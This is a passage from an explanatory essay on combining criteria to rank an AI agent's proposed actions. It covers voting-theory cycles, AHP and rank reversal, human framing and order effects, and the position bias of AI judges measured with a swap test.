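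Hurley's objection is persuasive for three particular actions whose facts are already settled. It is less persuasive for a rubric that an agent will use thousands of times, because the designer chooses the rule before anyone knows which actions the agent will propose or how they will compare. Morreau also states a variant of the theorem for criteria that requires only a sufficiently rich variety of combinations, not every conceivable one. A designer can avoid this result by showing that the troublesome combinations cannot arise, but the disk example suggests that they can arise naturally.

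Another way around the problem is to use more information, such as grades. Arrow's rule receives only an order on each criterion, so it cannot distinguish a one-minute advantage from a one-hour advantage. Suppose a judge grades the three actions on speed, recoverability and permission, in that order, using the grades excellent, good, acceptable, poor and terrible. A receives excellent, terrible and acceptable; B receives good, excellent and poor; C receives poor, acceptable and excellent. These grades preserve the order on every criterion. Ranking the actions by their middle grade puts B first with "good" and leaves A and C tied on "acceptable".

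Median grading meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. *Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) proposes Majority Judgment, a related but more refined method, for choosing between scientific theories. Both methods need each grade to mean the same thing on every criterion, so that "good" speed is comparable with "good" permission. If the thresholds for the grades can vary freely, the grades add no usable information beyond rankings, and a result close to Arrow's applies again. The median also ignores how bad the worst grade is. In this example, it selects the action the other team has not agreed to, and it treats losing every log as no worse than losing the debug lines.

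### How often criteria conflict this badly

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cycles in published measurements of language models, treating each measure as a voter and each model as a candidate. On a test of formal logic, the measurements formed a cycle without any judge involved: GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length of output, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length.

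The researchers searched combinations of three measures in 57 subjects and found at least one cycle in 51 of the subjects. Cycles are therefore easy to find by searching, but they are uncommon in typical comparisons. Across 198,702 combinations of models, measures and subjects, counting measures pair by pair gave a consistent ranking 93.65 per cent of the time, compared with 66.64 per cent for random rankings.

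Rankings were almost always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but only 80.84 per cent of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. A rubric for agents' actions is likely to resemble the second case, because designers include speed, recoverability and permission to capture different things.

Gordienko and colleagues also describe conditions that rule out cycles, the best known of which is *single-peakedness*. It requires that the options can be arranged along a line so that each criterion has one best point, and options get worse the further they are from it in either direction. Three actions meet this condition exactly when at least one of them is never last on any criterion. The disk example fails because C is last on speed, A on recoverability and B on permission.

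Suppose the other team agrees to lend its disk, which moves B above A on permission and makes that order C, B, A. B now beats each rival on two of the three criteria, and C still beats A. The cycle is gone and the ranking is B, C, A, although the rubric hasn't changed.

Single-peakedness guarantees a consistent ranking when the number of criteria is odd, but a ranking can be consistent without it. Gordienko and colleagues therefore recommend checking the pairwise results directly if their conditions fail. If there is no full ranking, an evaluator should look for an option that beats all the others. If there is none, the evaluator should shortlist the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it, then choose from it according to the purpose at hand. Among 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, 40 gave a full ranking and another 21 had an overall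 winner. All but one of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the original set. In the disk example, the shortlist contains all three actions because they all belong to the cycle.

### Ways to combine the criteria

A *weighted sum*, the usual formula for a rubric score, can never produce a cycle, because it gives every action a single total. But it assumes that a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another at a fixed rate. If the judge grades each criterion instead of answering yes or no, the designer also has to choose the scales, and that choice can change the winner even when the weights stay the same.

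Suppose all three criteria have equal weight and the speed score falls linearly from 1 for an instant action to 0 for the slowest acceptable one. The table shows what happens when the designer changes the slowest acceptable time from forty minutes to four hours.

| Action | Speed (0 = 40 minutes) | Speed (0 = 4 hours) | Recoverability | Permission | Total (40 minutes) | Total (4 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
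| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.95 | 2.16 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 2.53 |

B wins on the shorter scale and C on the longer one. Stretching the scale shrinks the difference in score between ten minutes and forty, which has the same effect as giving speed less weight. A weight therefore means little until the designer defines the top and bottom of each scale.

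A *priority order* ranks the criteria and uses a lower one only to break ties on those above it. With permission at the top, the disk ranking is C, A, B. This rule is consistent and easy to explain, but it breaks Arrow's condition of non-dictatorship because the slightest difference in permission outweighs any difference in recoverability. Designers may want that for permission. They are less likely to want it for speed, because an action that finished one second sooner would then rank higher even if it destroyed the logs.

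Ignoring small differences, the natural repair, can bring the cycles back. Bar-Hillel and Margalit discuss a rule of this kind that the psychologist Amos Tversky studied in 1969, the *lexicographic semi-order*. Suppose a judge chooses the faster action unless the times differ by less than five minutes, and otherwise chooses the action that saves more log lines. Action X takes 10 minutes and saves 50 per cent of the lines, Y takes 14 minutes and saves 70 per cent, and Z takes 18 minutes and saves 90 per cent. The judge prefers Y to X and Z to Y because the times are close and the slower action saves more lines, but it prefers X to Z because X is eight minutes faster.

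Fixed bands avoid this. If actions under 15 minutes form one band and actions from 15 to 30 minutes form another, with actions in the same band counted as equally fast, the ranking is Y, X, Z. But 14 and 16 minutes then fall into different bands, while 1 and 14 share one. Bar-Hillel and Margalit accept the semi-order as a shortcut and compare it to rounding in arithmetic, which is reasonable when the effort of exact calculation outweighs the harm of an occasional mistake.

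*Minimum standards* can also remove a cycle. In the disk example, any standard that excludes exactly one action removes it, but the choice of standard decides the winner. Requiring at least an arguable case for permission excludes B, and C then beats A. Requiring that order records survive excludes A, and B then beats C. Requiring the agent to finish within half an hour excludes C, and A then beats B. A standard makes sense where nothing could compensate for failing it, but it is a poor way to break a tie, because the designer is then choosing the winner without saying so.

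*Outranking methods* also compare actions in pairs, but they limit how far an advantage on one criterion can offset a disadvantage on another. The French researcher Bernard Roy developed the best known, ELECTRE, in the 1960s. In its basic form, one action outranks another if the criteria on which it is at least as good carry a large enough share of the total weight, and it is not drastically worse on any other criterion.

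With equal weights, A over B, B over C and C over A each have two-thirds of the weight in their favour. The cycle remains if the required share is 60 per cent, but no action outranks any other if it is 70 per cent. Under the second test, a designer could rule that no action that destroys all the logs may outrank one that saves them all. This rule cancels A's win over B and leaves B over C and C over A, so B is the only action that no other action outranks. B still does not outrank A, because it is better on only one of the three criteria. ELECTRE allows two actions to remain unranked against each other in this way.

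PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, uses the size of each advantage. For each criterion, the designer chooses a function that converts a difference into a strength of preference between 0 and 1, so a lead of two minutes might count for 0.1 and a lead of an hour for 1. The weighted average of these strengths measures how strongly one action beats another. Each action then gets two scores, one for how strongly it beats the other actions on average and one for how strongly they beat it.

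PROMETHEE I ranks one action above another only if the two figures do not conflict. PROMETHEE II subtracts one figure from the other, so it always gives a full ranking, possibly with ties. If even the smallest advantage counts as 1 and the weights are equal, all three disk actions tie. As with Borda scores, adding an action to the list can change the order of the others.

### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

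The methods above need weights, which people often find hard to produce directly. *How to make a decision* (Saaty, 1990) introduces the *Analytic Hierarchy Process* (AHP), which derives weights from pairwise comparisons. The decision maker arranges the problem in levels, with the goal at the top, the criteria below it and the options at the bottom, then compares the items on each level in pairs.

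Each comparison is a ratio, usually on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (vastly more important). Suppose a designer judges permission 3 times as important as recoverability, recoverability 3 times as important as speed, and permission 5 times as important as speed. These ratios fill the upper right of a matrix, and their reciprocals fill the lower left.

| | Permission | Recoverability | Speed | Weight |
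|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.637 |
| Recoverability | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 0.258 |
| Speed | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.105 |

With three items, each item's weight is the cube root of the product of the numbers in its row, divided by the sum of the three cube roots. For permission the root is ∛(1 × 3 × 5) = 2.47. The other roots are 1 and 0.41, so permission's weight is 2.47/3.87, or 0.637. Saaty defines the weights as the matrix's principal eigenvector, the set of positive weights that keep the same proportions when the matrix multiplies them. For three items the two methods give identical results.

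The answers do not quite fit together. If permission is 3 times as important as recoverability, and recoverability 3 times as important as speed, then permission should be 9 times as important as speed, yet the designer said 5. To measure the mismatch, multiply the first row by the weights and divide by the first weight:

λ = (1 × 0.637 + 3 × 0.258 + 5 × 0.105) / 0.637 ≈ 3.039.

For a perfectly consistent matrix of n items, λ equals n. The *consistency index* is (λ − n)/(n − 1), which here is 0.039/2, or about 0.019. The *consistency ratio* divides this index by the average index of matrices filled in at random. Tummala and Wan's *On the Sampling Distribution of the Random Consistency Index* describes that average as the basis of the ratio. A common value of the average for three items is 0.58, which gives a ratio of about 0.03. The designer's answers pass because this is below the usual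 limit of 0.10.

Now suppose the designer gives the same first two answers but says that speed is 3 times as important as permission. The three judgements are 3, 3 and 1/3, which form a cycle. The product of every row is 1, so all three weights are equal. λ is 4.333, the consistency index is 0.667 and the consistency ratio is 1.15, which means the answers are less consistent than an average random matrix. The equal weights alone would not reveal the cycle, just as equal Bradley–Terry strengths do not, but the high ratio is a sign that the designer should reconsider the answers.

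However, the ratio does not reliably detect cycles, so an analyst who cares about them should look for them directly. If each preference in the cycle is 1.2 to 1, the consistency ratio is about 0.03 and the matrix passes easily. Conversely, someone who answers 9, 9 and 9 has a clear order but scores 0.48 and fails, because a consistent last answer would be 81 and the scale stops at 9.

Once the criteria have weights, the judge compares the options in the same way under each criterion. The results give each option a share, and the shares under each criterion add up to 1. AHP then multiplies each share by the criterion's weight and adds up the results for each option.

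### Rank reversal

When results are turned into shares, adding an option can reverse the order of the existing options, even though none of the judgements about them has changed. *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (Belton and Gear, 1983) identified this effect, called *rank reversal*. It can happen even when the new option is a copy of an old one.

In the following example, the three criteria have equal weight, and the middle columns show the options' relative merits. Every comparison is perfectly consistent.

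| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Score without the copy | Score with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.451 | 0.365 |
| Q | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.470 | 0.289 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.079 | 0.057 |
| Copy of Q | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.289 |

Q is ahead at first, but adding a copy of Q puts P ahead. The copy cuts Q's share of the merit on criterion 1 from 9/11 to 9/20. P's main strength is criterion 2, where the copy is weak, so P's share there falls only from 9/11 to 9/12.

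Saaty and Luis Vargas replied in 1984 that such reversals can be legitimate because an option's value may depend on how many others like it there are. Someone shopping for an unusual hat, for example, might lose interest on seeing a shelf full of them. AHP later came in two versions. The distributive mode allows these reversals, and the ideal mode divides each result by the best result on that criterion. In the ideal mode, Q scores 0.70 and P scores 0.67, with or without the copy.

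In the ideal mode, adding a copy of an existing option cannot reverse the order, but adding a different option sometimes can. If someone added an option twice as good as Q on criterion 1 and poor on the others, Q's score on that criterion would halve and P would move ahead. Barzilai and Golany, in *An Axiomatic Framework for Aggregating Weights and Weight-Ratio Matrices*, show that multiplying merits instead of adding shares avoids reversal. With equal weights, P's merits multiply to 72 and Q's to 81, and no new option can change either product. However, a very low value on one criterion can greatly lower the whole result.

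*Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* sensibly argues that rank reversal limits where the method is suitable but doesn't invalidate it. Saaty's defence works when scarcity matters, but it is weak in the full-disk example, where a second proposal to move the logs has no bearing on whether moving them is better than deleting them. Since an agent's proposals may include near-duplicates, a designer using AHP should remove them or choose a version of the method that ignores them.

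According to *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004), when the criteria have several levels, deleting a criterion on which all the options are equal can also reverse a ranking. A designer who drops a criterion from a rubric because it never separates the candidates may therefore change the result.

Other methods have the same weakness. If the slowest proposal always sets the bottom of the speed scale in the earlier weighted sum, adding a four-hour action with middling marks elsewhere would move C ahead of B. Gordienko and colleagues found reversals in 44 of 57 subjects when they averaged the models' ranks across measures. In one case, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the comparison, moved Claude 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it.

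### The money pump

In the classic argument that a cycle is harmful, someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little to replace any option with one they prefer. Starting with C, this person pays to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C. They now have the original option and less money, and the seller can repeat the process.

The agent in the disk example could go through the same loop. Suppose it plans to do C, and each reconsideration takes a minute during which the shop cannot record orders. The judge prefers B to C, so the agent switches to B, then to A, and after three minutes it is back at C. Stopping after a fixed number of comparisons ends the loop, but then the order of the comparisons decides the winner, as in a knockout. The loop also ends once the agent acts, because nobody can switch back after the logs are gone.

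One reply is that a person who foresees the offers can avoid being exploited. Suppose refusing any offer ends the trading. Someone who has swapped C for B and is considering swapping B for A can foresee that they would then accept the last offer and end up with C. They prefer B to C, so they stop at B, having paid once for something they prefer to what they started with. The simple pump therefore works only on people who consider one step at a time. This reply is a weak defence for a judge that is given two actions and no information about later comparisons.

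Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue instead that some cycles are correct. Suppose runner A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 60 per cent of the time, and C beats A 65 per cent of the time. A gambler who gets a fixed prize for picking the winner should back A against B, B against C and C against A. A seller can't pump money out of this gambler by offering to swap a bet on A for a bet on C in the race between A and B, because C isn't running. If the seller offers to change the race as well, the gambler will pay only until the bet is on C against A, which has the best odds.

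The reply depends on the value of a choice changing with the alternative, as a bet's value changes with the opponent. The value of an agent's next step usually doesn't change this way. Deleting the logs, for example, does the same thing to the server whichever proposals the judge rejected. For choices of this sort, Bar-Hillel and Margalit defend cyclic rules only on the practical grounds that the rules are simple and give a reason for choosing between options that may be about equally good.

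### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

The methods that always return a full ranking assume that any two actions stand in one of three relations: one is better, the other is better, or they are equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that this list is incomplete. She starts from the *small-improvement argument*, which other philosophers had also used. Suppose a careful judge thinks that neither B nor C is better. A slightly improved version of C, called C+, takes 39 minutes instead of 40 and is clearly better than C. If B and C were equally good, C+ would also have to be better than B. But the judge may reasonably think that saving one minute is not enough to decide between saving every log line and having clear permission. In that case, B and C were not equally good.

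In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang concludes that such options are comparable but *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her argument for comparability uses Mozart and Michelangelo as creative artists. Mozart is plainly better than a very bad sculptor. She then considers a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that ends with Michelangelo. Chang holds that a small improvement of one kind cannot make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too.

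There are three main replies. Joseph Raz accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equal, and concludes that they are incomparable. John Broome thinks "better than" is vague, so in these cases it is indeterminate which option is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Others say that one option is better or that they are equal, but we don't know which. A judge who is very unsure about B and C would naturally stay unsure after a one-minute improvement. Another objection is that Chang's series of sculptors resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to matter but removing enough of them does.

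A designer can use this argument as a test without settling the dispute. When a judge declares a tie, the designer can improve one action slightly and ask again. If the judge now prefers the improved action, the two were nearly equal, and recording half a win for each is fair. If the judge still has no preference, half a win misrepresents the verdict, and it would be better to pass both actions to a person or apply a further criterion. The designer can't tell these cases apart if the prompt allows only "1" or "2".

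Gaps in preference can also leave an agent with a worse action than the one it planned. An agent that plans to do C+ might switch to B, since the judge does not prefer C+ to B, and then to C, since the judge does not prefer B to C. Neither switch goes against the judge's preferences, but C is worse than C+. The agent can avoid this by refusing any action that is worse than one it has already given up. That requires a record of the actions it has given up, which a judge that sees only the current pair does not have.

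## Experiments with people: wording, order and changing preferences

Most experiments on how wording and order affect human judges did not involve AI. They used imaginary epidemics, second-hand books and runaway trains, so their results apply to a person reviewing an agent's actions only to the extent that the two tasks are similar.

### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Another 155 students chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. In this version, 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a 1/3 chance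 that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. In the first group, 72 per cent chose the sure option, compared with 22 per cent in the second.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. If people see the outcomes as gains, saving 200 lives seems more than a third as good as saving 600, so the sure option is attractive. If they see the outcomes as losses, 400 deaths seem more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so the gamble is attractive.

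A person reviewing an agent's actions could face a choice with the same structure. In the disk example, deleting the debug lines might mean a certain loss of 30 per cent of the log, while a riskier script might have a 70 per cent chance of losing nothing and a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. If reviewers react as the students did, they will favour the first action when the summary counts surviving lines and the second when it counts lost lines. The disease problem is only an analogy when neither action is a gamble.

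Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from framing effects. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave close variants of the problem to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On the first such problem they saw, 68 per cent of the philosophers chose the sure option when the text counted lives saved, and 21 per cent when it counted deaths. The figures for the others were 57 and 17 per cent. Philosophers who already knew about framing effects were no less prone to them.

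David Mandel has argued that these answers may be rational. People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The sure option is then better in the first version than in the second, so the two versions don't state the same facts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should produce the same pattern regardless of the order in which people see the problems, but answers moved closer to an even split when the problem followed a similar one with the opposite wording. This evidence isn't conclusive, because someone who has just answered the opposite version may want to be consistent however they read the numbers. A designer can avoid the ambiguity by stating that exactly 70 per cent of the lines will survive and exactly 30 per cent will not.

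### Choosing and rejecting

Asking which of two actions to approve may give a different result from asking which one to block. *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later* (Shafir and Cheek, 2024) describes an experiment that Shafir published in 1993, in which people decided a custody case between two divorced parents. One parent was unremarkable, with average income, average health and a reasonable rapport with the child. The other had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also minor health problems and a lot of travel for work.

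Some participants decided which parent should get custody, and others decided which should be denied it. If the two questions were opposites, the share awarding custody to the second parent and the share denying it would add up to 100 per cent, but they added up to 119. Shafir concluded that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject, so an option with many of both does well when people are choosing and badly when they are rejecting. Deleting the logs is that kind of option, because it frees the disk fastest but destroys the most.

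Direct replications have mostly failed to reproduce the result. *Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2023) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two problems gave similar results, two gave opposite results and four showed no effect. The average standardised effect was −0.01, compared with 0.32 in the original. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in a record of replications, also lists a failed replication by the international project Many Labs 2, which found a small effect in the opposite direction.

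Shafir and Cheek reply that people now judge the original descriptions differently. When they asked people to rate the parents' attributes in 2022, several that were meant to be neutral, such as average working hours, were rated clearly positive. They rewrote the custody problem using the new ratings. In one version, with 552 participants, 71 per cent of those awarding custody and 57 per cent of those denying it chose the parent with more strengths and weaknesses, a total of 128 per cent. Another version, with 564 participants, gave a total of 119 per cent. Their explanation is plausible but hard to check, because they publish no numerical ratings from the original period for comparison.

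A rival theory, accentuation, proposes that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so differences between the options count for more when they choose. The better option would then win by a larger margin when people choose than when they reject. Chandrashekar and colleagues found support for this theory, and Ganzach (2025) also favors it in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*.

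But accentuation changes only the size of a majority, so it can't by itself explain why most people asked to award custody chose the same parent as most people asked to deny it. Careless reading is also an unlikely explanation. If 71 per cent really preferred that parent, two-thirds of the people asked to deny custody would have had to answer the wrong way round for 57 per cent to deny it to that parent.

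A designer has reason to test whether the wording of a question biases human reviewers of AI actions, but not to assume that it does. The designer can ask some reviewers which of two actions should go ahead and others which should be blocked. If the wording makes no difference, the share who would allow an action and the share who would block it should add up to about 100 per cent.

### Philosophers and runaway trains

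The best-known experiments on order used pairs of moral dilemmas. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push a person into the boxcar's path. Most people object to pushing. Many accept flipping the switch, but fewer do so if they have just considered pushing.

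In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared professional philosophers with two other groups and found order effects of similar size in all three. In their 2015 study, they tried to eliminate the effect. Participants rated each case from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Some saw Push, and others saw a variant called Drop, in which the agent pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path.

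The average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The rating for Push hardly changed, from 5.5 to 5.2. As a result, 24 per cent of people rated Switch and Push the same when Switch came first, and 45 per cent did when Push came first. People's less certain judgement shifted towards their more certain one.

Half the participants were told to reflect, including on how they might respond to different versions of the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order effect was no smaller. It was also no smaller among people who said they were experts on these problems or had held stable opinions about them beforehand. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. This group of 99 is too small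 to show that specialists are more affected by order than other philosophers, but the result gives no sign that they are less affected. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed the order effects among philosophers.

These experiments changed the order in which people judged separate cases, not the order of two options within one comparison, so they are only an analogy for position bias in a pairwise test. They apply more directly to scoring a queue of proposed actions one at a time. A reviewer who has just rejected a plan to wipe the whole disk may judge a plan to delete old logs more harshly than a reviewer who sees the log plan first. Shuffling the queue separately for each reviewer keeps a single order from pushing everyone's scores the same way, though order can still affect each reviewer's scores.

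A written principle may not keep judgements stable either. After judging the cases in the 2012 study, participants said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62 per cent of philosophers who saw Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw Push first. He suspects that some of them judged the cases first and then picked a principle to fit.

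The 2015 study did not reproduce this result, with 59 and 62 per cent accepting the doctrine. It did find that philosophers' views on harming someone face to face depended on whether they had seen Push or Drop. The evidence is mixed, but it is a good reason to settle a rubric and its weights before anyone sees the candidate actions, since people who set the weights afterwards may choose ones that justify their favourite.

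### Seeing the options together

In pairwise comparison the judge always sees an alternative, and seeing one can by itself reverse a preference. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. Some students saw two dictionaries, and the rest saw only one of them. The website Read the Sequences gives the average prices.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
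|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | Like new | Torn cover, otherwise like new |
| Average price when seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Average price when seen together | $19 | $27 |

The evidence that students who saw only one dictionary preferred A was weak on its own (p = 0.1), but the change between the two conditions was highly significant. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many studies that found such reversals.

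Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. They therefore rely mostly on condition when they see one dictionary, but also consider the number of entries when they see both.

Hsee tested this by making a difficult attribute easier to judge. In one experiment, 202 students priced CD players. One player had less distortion than the other (0.003 per cent against 0.01 per cent) but held 5 discs instead of 20. Students who saw both would pay more for the player with less distortion. Among students who saw only one, those shown the player that held more discs would pay more. He then told other students that distortion on most players ranged from 0.002 to 0.012 per cent. These students favoured the player with less distortion whether they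 saw one player or both.

This result applies directly to people scoring AI actions. An agent might report that an action will free 40 gigabytes, which means little to a reviewer who doesn't know how quickly the shop fills the disk. Comparing it with an action that frees 4 gigabytes makes the number easier to use. Stating in the rubric that the shop needs 10 gigabytes a day also helps, even when the reviewer scores each action separately.

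Whether comparison improves the verdict depends on which attribute deserves more weight. It probably helps with the dictionaries, because a buyer will use the entries more than the cover. The benefit is less clear in an earlier experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, which Hsee describes. People considered ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. When they saw two settlements together, most preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour over $500 each. When they judged each settlement alone, most rated the equal split higher. The comparison drew attention to the extra $100, and someone who cares about fairness might think the separate ratings were wiser.

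Comparison can also exaggerate a difference that has no practical importance. Ten minutes looks much better than forty when the numbers are side by side, even if the shop is closed for the night and no customer is waiting. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, points out that the experiments leave open whether judging options separately or side by side is reliable at all. Hsee's advice to job applicants has the same implication. He suggests that candidates whose strengths are hard to judge alone should try to be interviewed alongside their rivals, and that those whose strengths are obvious should try to be interviewed separately. Whoever decides whether reviewers see an agent's proposals separately or together can influence the result in the same way.

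### Gambles that seem to go in circles

Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment is the classic evidence that one person's preferences can form a cycle. He used five gambles. From each gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose by 1/24, from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell by 25 cents, from $5.00 to $4.00. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win.

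Tversky first screened 18 students and kept the eight who showed signs of the pattern he was looking for. Each then judged every pair 20 times. Most tended to choose the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours and the better chance when the gambles were far apart, which fits the lexicographic semi-order, the rule of ignoring small differences. Because he had selected the students, the experiment could show that preference cycles occur but not how common they are.

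Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober raised a statistical objection in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Tversky's test looked at which gamble a person chose more often in each pair. But someone whose preferences are consistently ordered at every moment can still produce a cycle in these majorities if the order changes over time. Suppose a reviewer spends a third of the time with each of the three orders from Condorcet's election, ABC, BCA and CAB. They will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

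Adding up the three win rates is a way to tell some of these cases apart. No single order can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so at most two of the three statements can be true at any moment. If the reviewer always has a consistent order, the three rates therefore can't add up to more than 2. A mixture of consistent orders could produce three rates of two-thirds, which add up to exactly 2, but not three rates of 80 per cent, which add up to 2.4.

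Regenwetter and his colleagues re-examined Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies, and concluded that much of the supposed evidence for cycles was compatible with transitive preferences that vary. With only three options, compatibility is weak evidence for such preferences, because two-thirds of all possible sets of win rates are compatible with them. With five options, the win rates must meet more conditions, so compatibility is stronger evidence.

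The objection applies to any human or AI judge that answers the same questions repeatedly. But which explanation is right may not matter much to someone choosing an action. A reviewer whose ranking changes from hour to hour can't be exploited by a money pump at any single moment, but will still approve different actions at different times of day.

### Ranking school essays

The best evidence in favour of comparing in pairs comes from schools. In *comparative judgement*, teachers look at two pieces of pupils' work and decide which is better, and a model such as Bradley–Terry turns many of these decisions into a scale. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 49 such assessments, Verhavert and colleagues found that 10 to 14 comparisons per piece were enough for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90.

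The usual figure compares the spread of the estimated scores with their uncertainty:

reliability = (V − E) / V,

where V is the variance of the estimated scores and E is the average squared error of those estimates. If V is 4 and E is 0.4, the reliability is 0.9. In other words, nine-tenths of the variation reflects differences between the essays as the judges saw them, and the rest is noise.

Some of the highest reliability figures came from *adaptive* comparative judgement, in which software pairs essays that seem similar in quality. Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment showed with simulations in 2015 that this pairing can inflate the reliability figure. Suppose an average essay wins its first few comparisons by luck. The software then pairs it with other early winners. If it wins half of those comparisons, the model keeps its score high because the other essays also have high scores. It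 may never be compared with the average essays that would reveal the mistake. Errors like this spread the scores out, so V grows and the reported reliability rises, even though the teachers agree no more than before.

A safer check is to split the judges into two groups, fit a separate scale for each, and see how closely the scales match. The same caution applies to a system that makes fewer comparisons by pairing an agent's strongest proposals with each other.

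Comparative judgement shows that people can produce a stable ranking from pairwise verdicts. It gives weaker support for using fixed criteria, because the teachers usually answer one broad question about quality and rely on their own expertise instead of a detailed rubric. A finished essay is also more like a completed run than a proposed command, since everything the judge needs is on the page. Teachers may also agree reliably because they share a bias, such as a preference for long words.

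### Rating and ranking AI answers

Labelling AI answers for training is much closer to reviewing an agent's proposals. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover had human and AI annotators score language models' answers from 1 to 7 and also compare answers in pairs. The preferences implied by the scores disagreed with the pairwise preferences about 60 per cent of the time for both kinds of annotator.

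Scores and choices can disagree without contradicting each other. Someone who gives two answers a 5 can still prefer one of them, because a seven-point scale can't record small differences. A designer should count such ties separately from true contradictions, since a finer scale might fix the ties but would do little to reduce the contradictions.

The researchers also found that human annotators tended to favor answers packed with information when scoring them individually, but accurate answers when comparing them. Hsee's account may explain this. A reader can see at once that an answer is detailed, but may not notice a false date until another answer gives a different one. The same could happen when a reviewer assesses an agent's proposals. A long, thorough plan could look good alone, but a shorter plan that mentions the missing backup may reveal the omission. If neither plan mentions it,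 comparing them won't help.

These annotators were judging text, and the study used models from 2023, so the 60 per cent figure is not an estimate for people who approve commands today. Reviewing a command also requires predicting its effect on a particular server, which may be harder than spotting an error in an answer. The disagreement between the two formats is more likely to carry over to commands than its exact size is.

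The format also affected which model seemed better. Bansal and his colleagues used the scores to guide one model's answers and the pairwise preferences to guide another's. The model guided by pairwise preferences did better when evaluators compared answers, but not when they scored them. A team that uses pairwise verdicts both to guide an agent's actions and to test the agent could therefore measure an improvement that separate scores would not show.

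## Experiments with AI judges: the order in which the actions are shown

In most order experiments with people, the participants judged one case after another. AI judges allow a more direct test of position bias. A researcher can show a model actions B and C, then show it C and B in a new conversation, where it has no memory of its first answer and so can't try to stay consistent with it. Reversing the order changes the choice in about 2 per cent of pairs for some judges and in almost 80 per cent for others.

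### The swap test and its two measures

If a judge picks the first slot in both halves of a swap test, it has chosen B once and C once, so its verdict has reversed. A judge that must choose one of the two actions reverses its verdict exactly when it picks the same slot twice.

The reversal rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picks a different action when the order is swapped. The *lean* is how far the first slot's share of all verdicts is from one half. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the first slot twice on 20 pairs, the second slot twice on another 20, and the same action twice on the other 60. The reversal rate is 40 per cent, but the lean is zero because the preferences for the first and second slots cancel out, leaving each slot with 100 of the 200 verdicts.

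If f is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first slot twice, and s is the share on which it picks the second slot twice, then

reversal rate = f + s, and lean = |f − s| / 2.

The lean is at most half the reversal rate, and it can be zero at any reversal rate. A small lean is somewhat reassuring to a researcher who averages thousands of verdicts, but not to someone whose agent is about to act on a single verdict.

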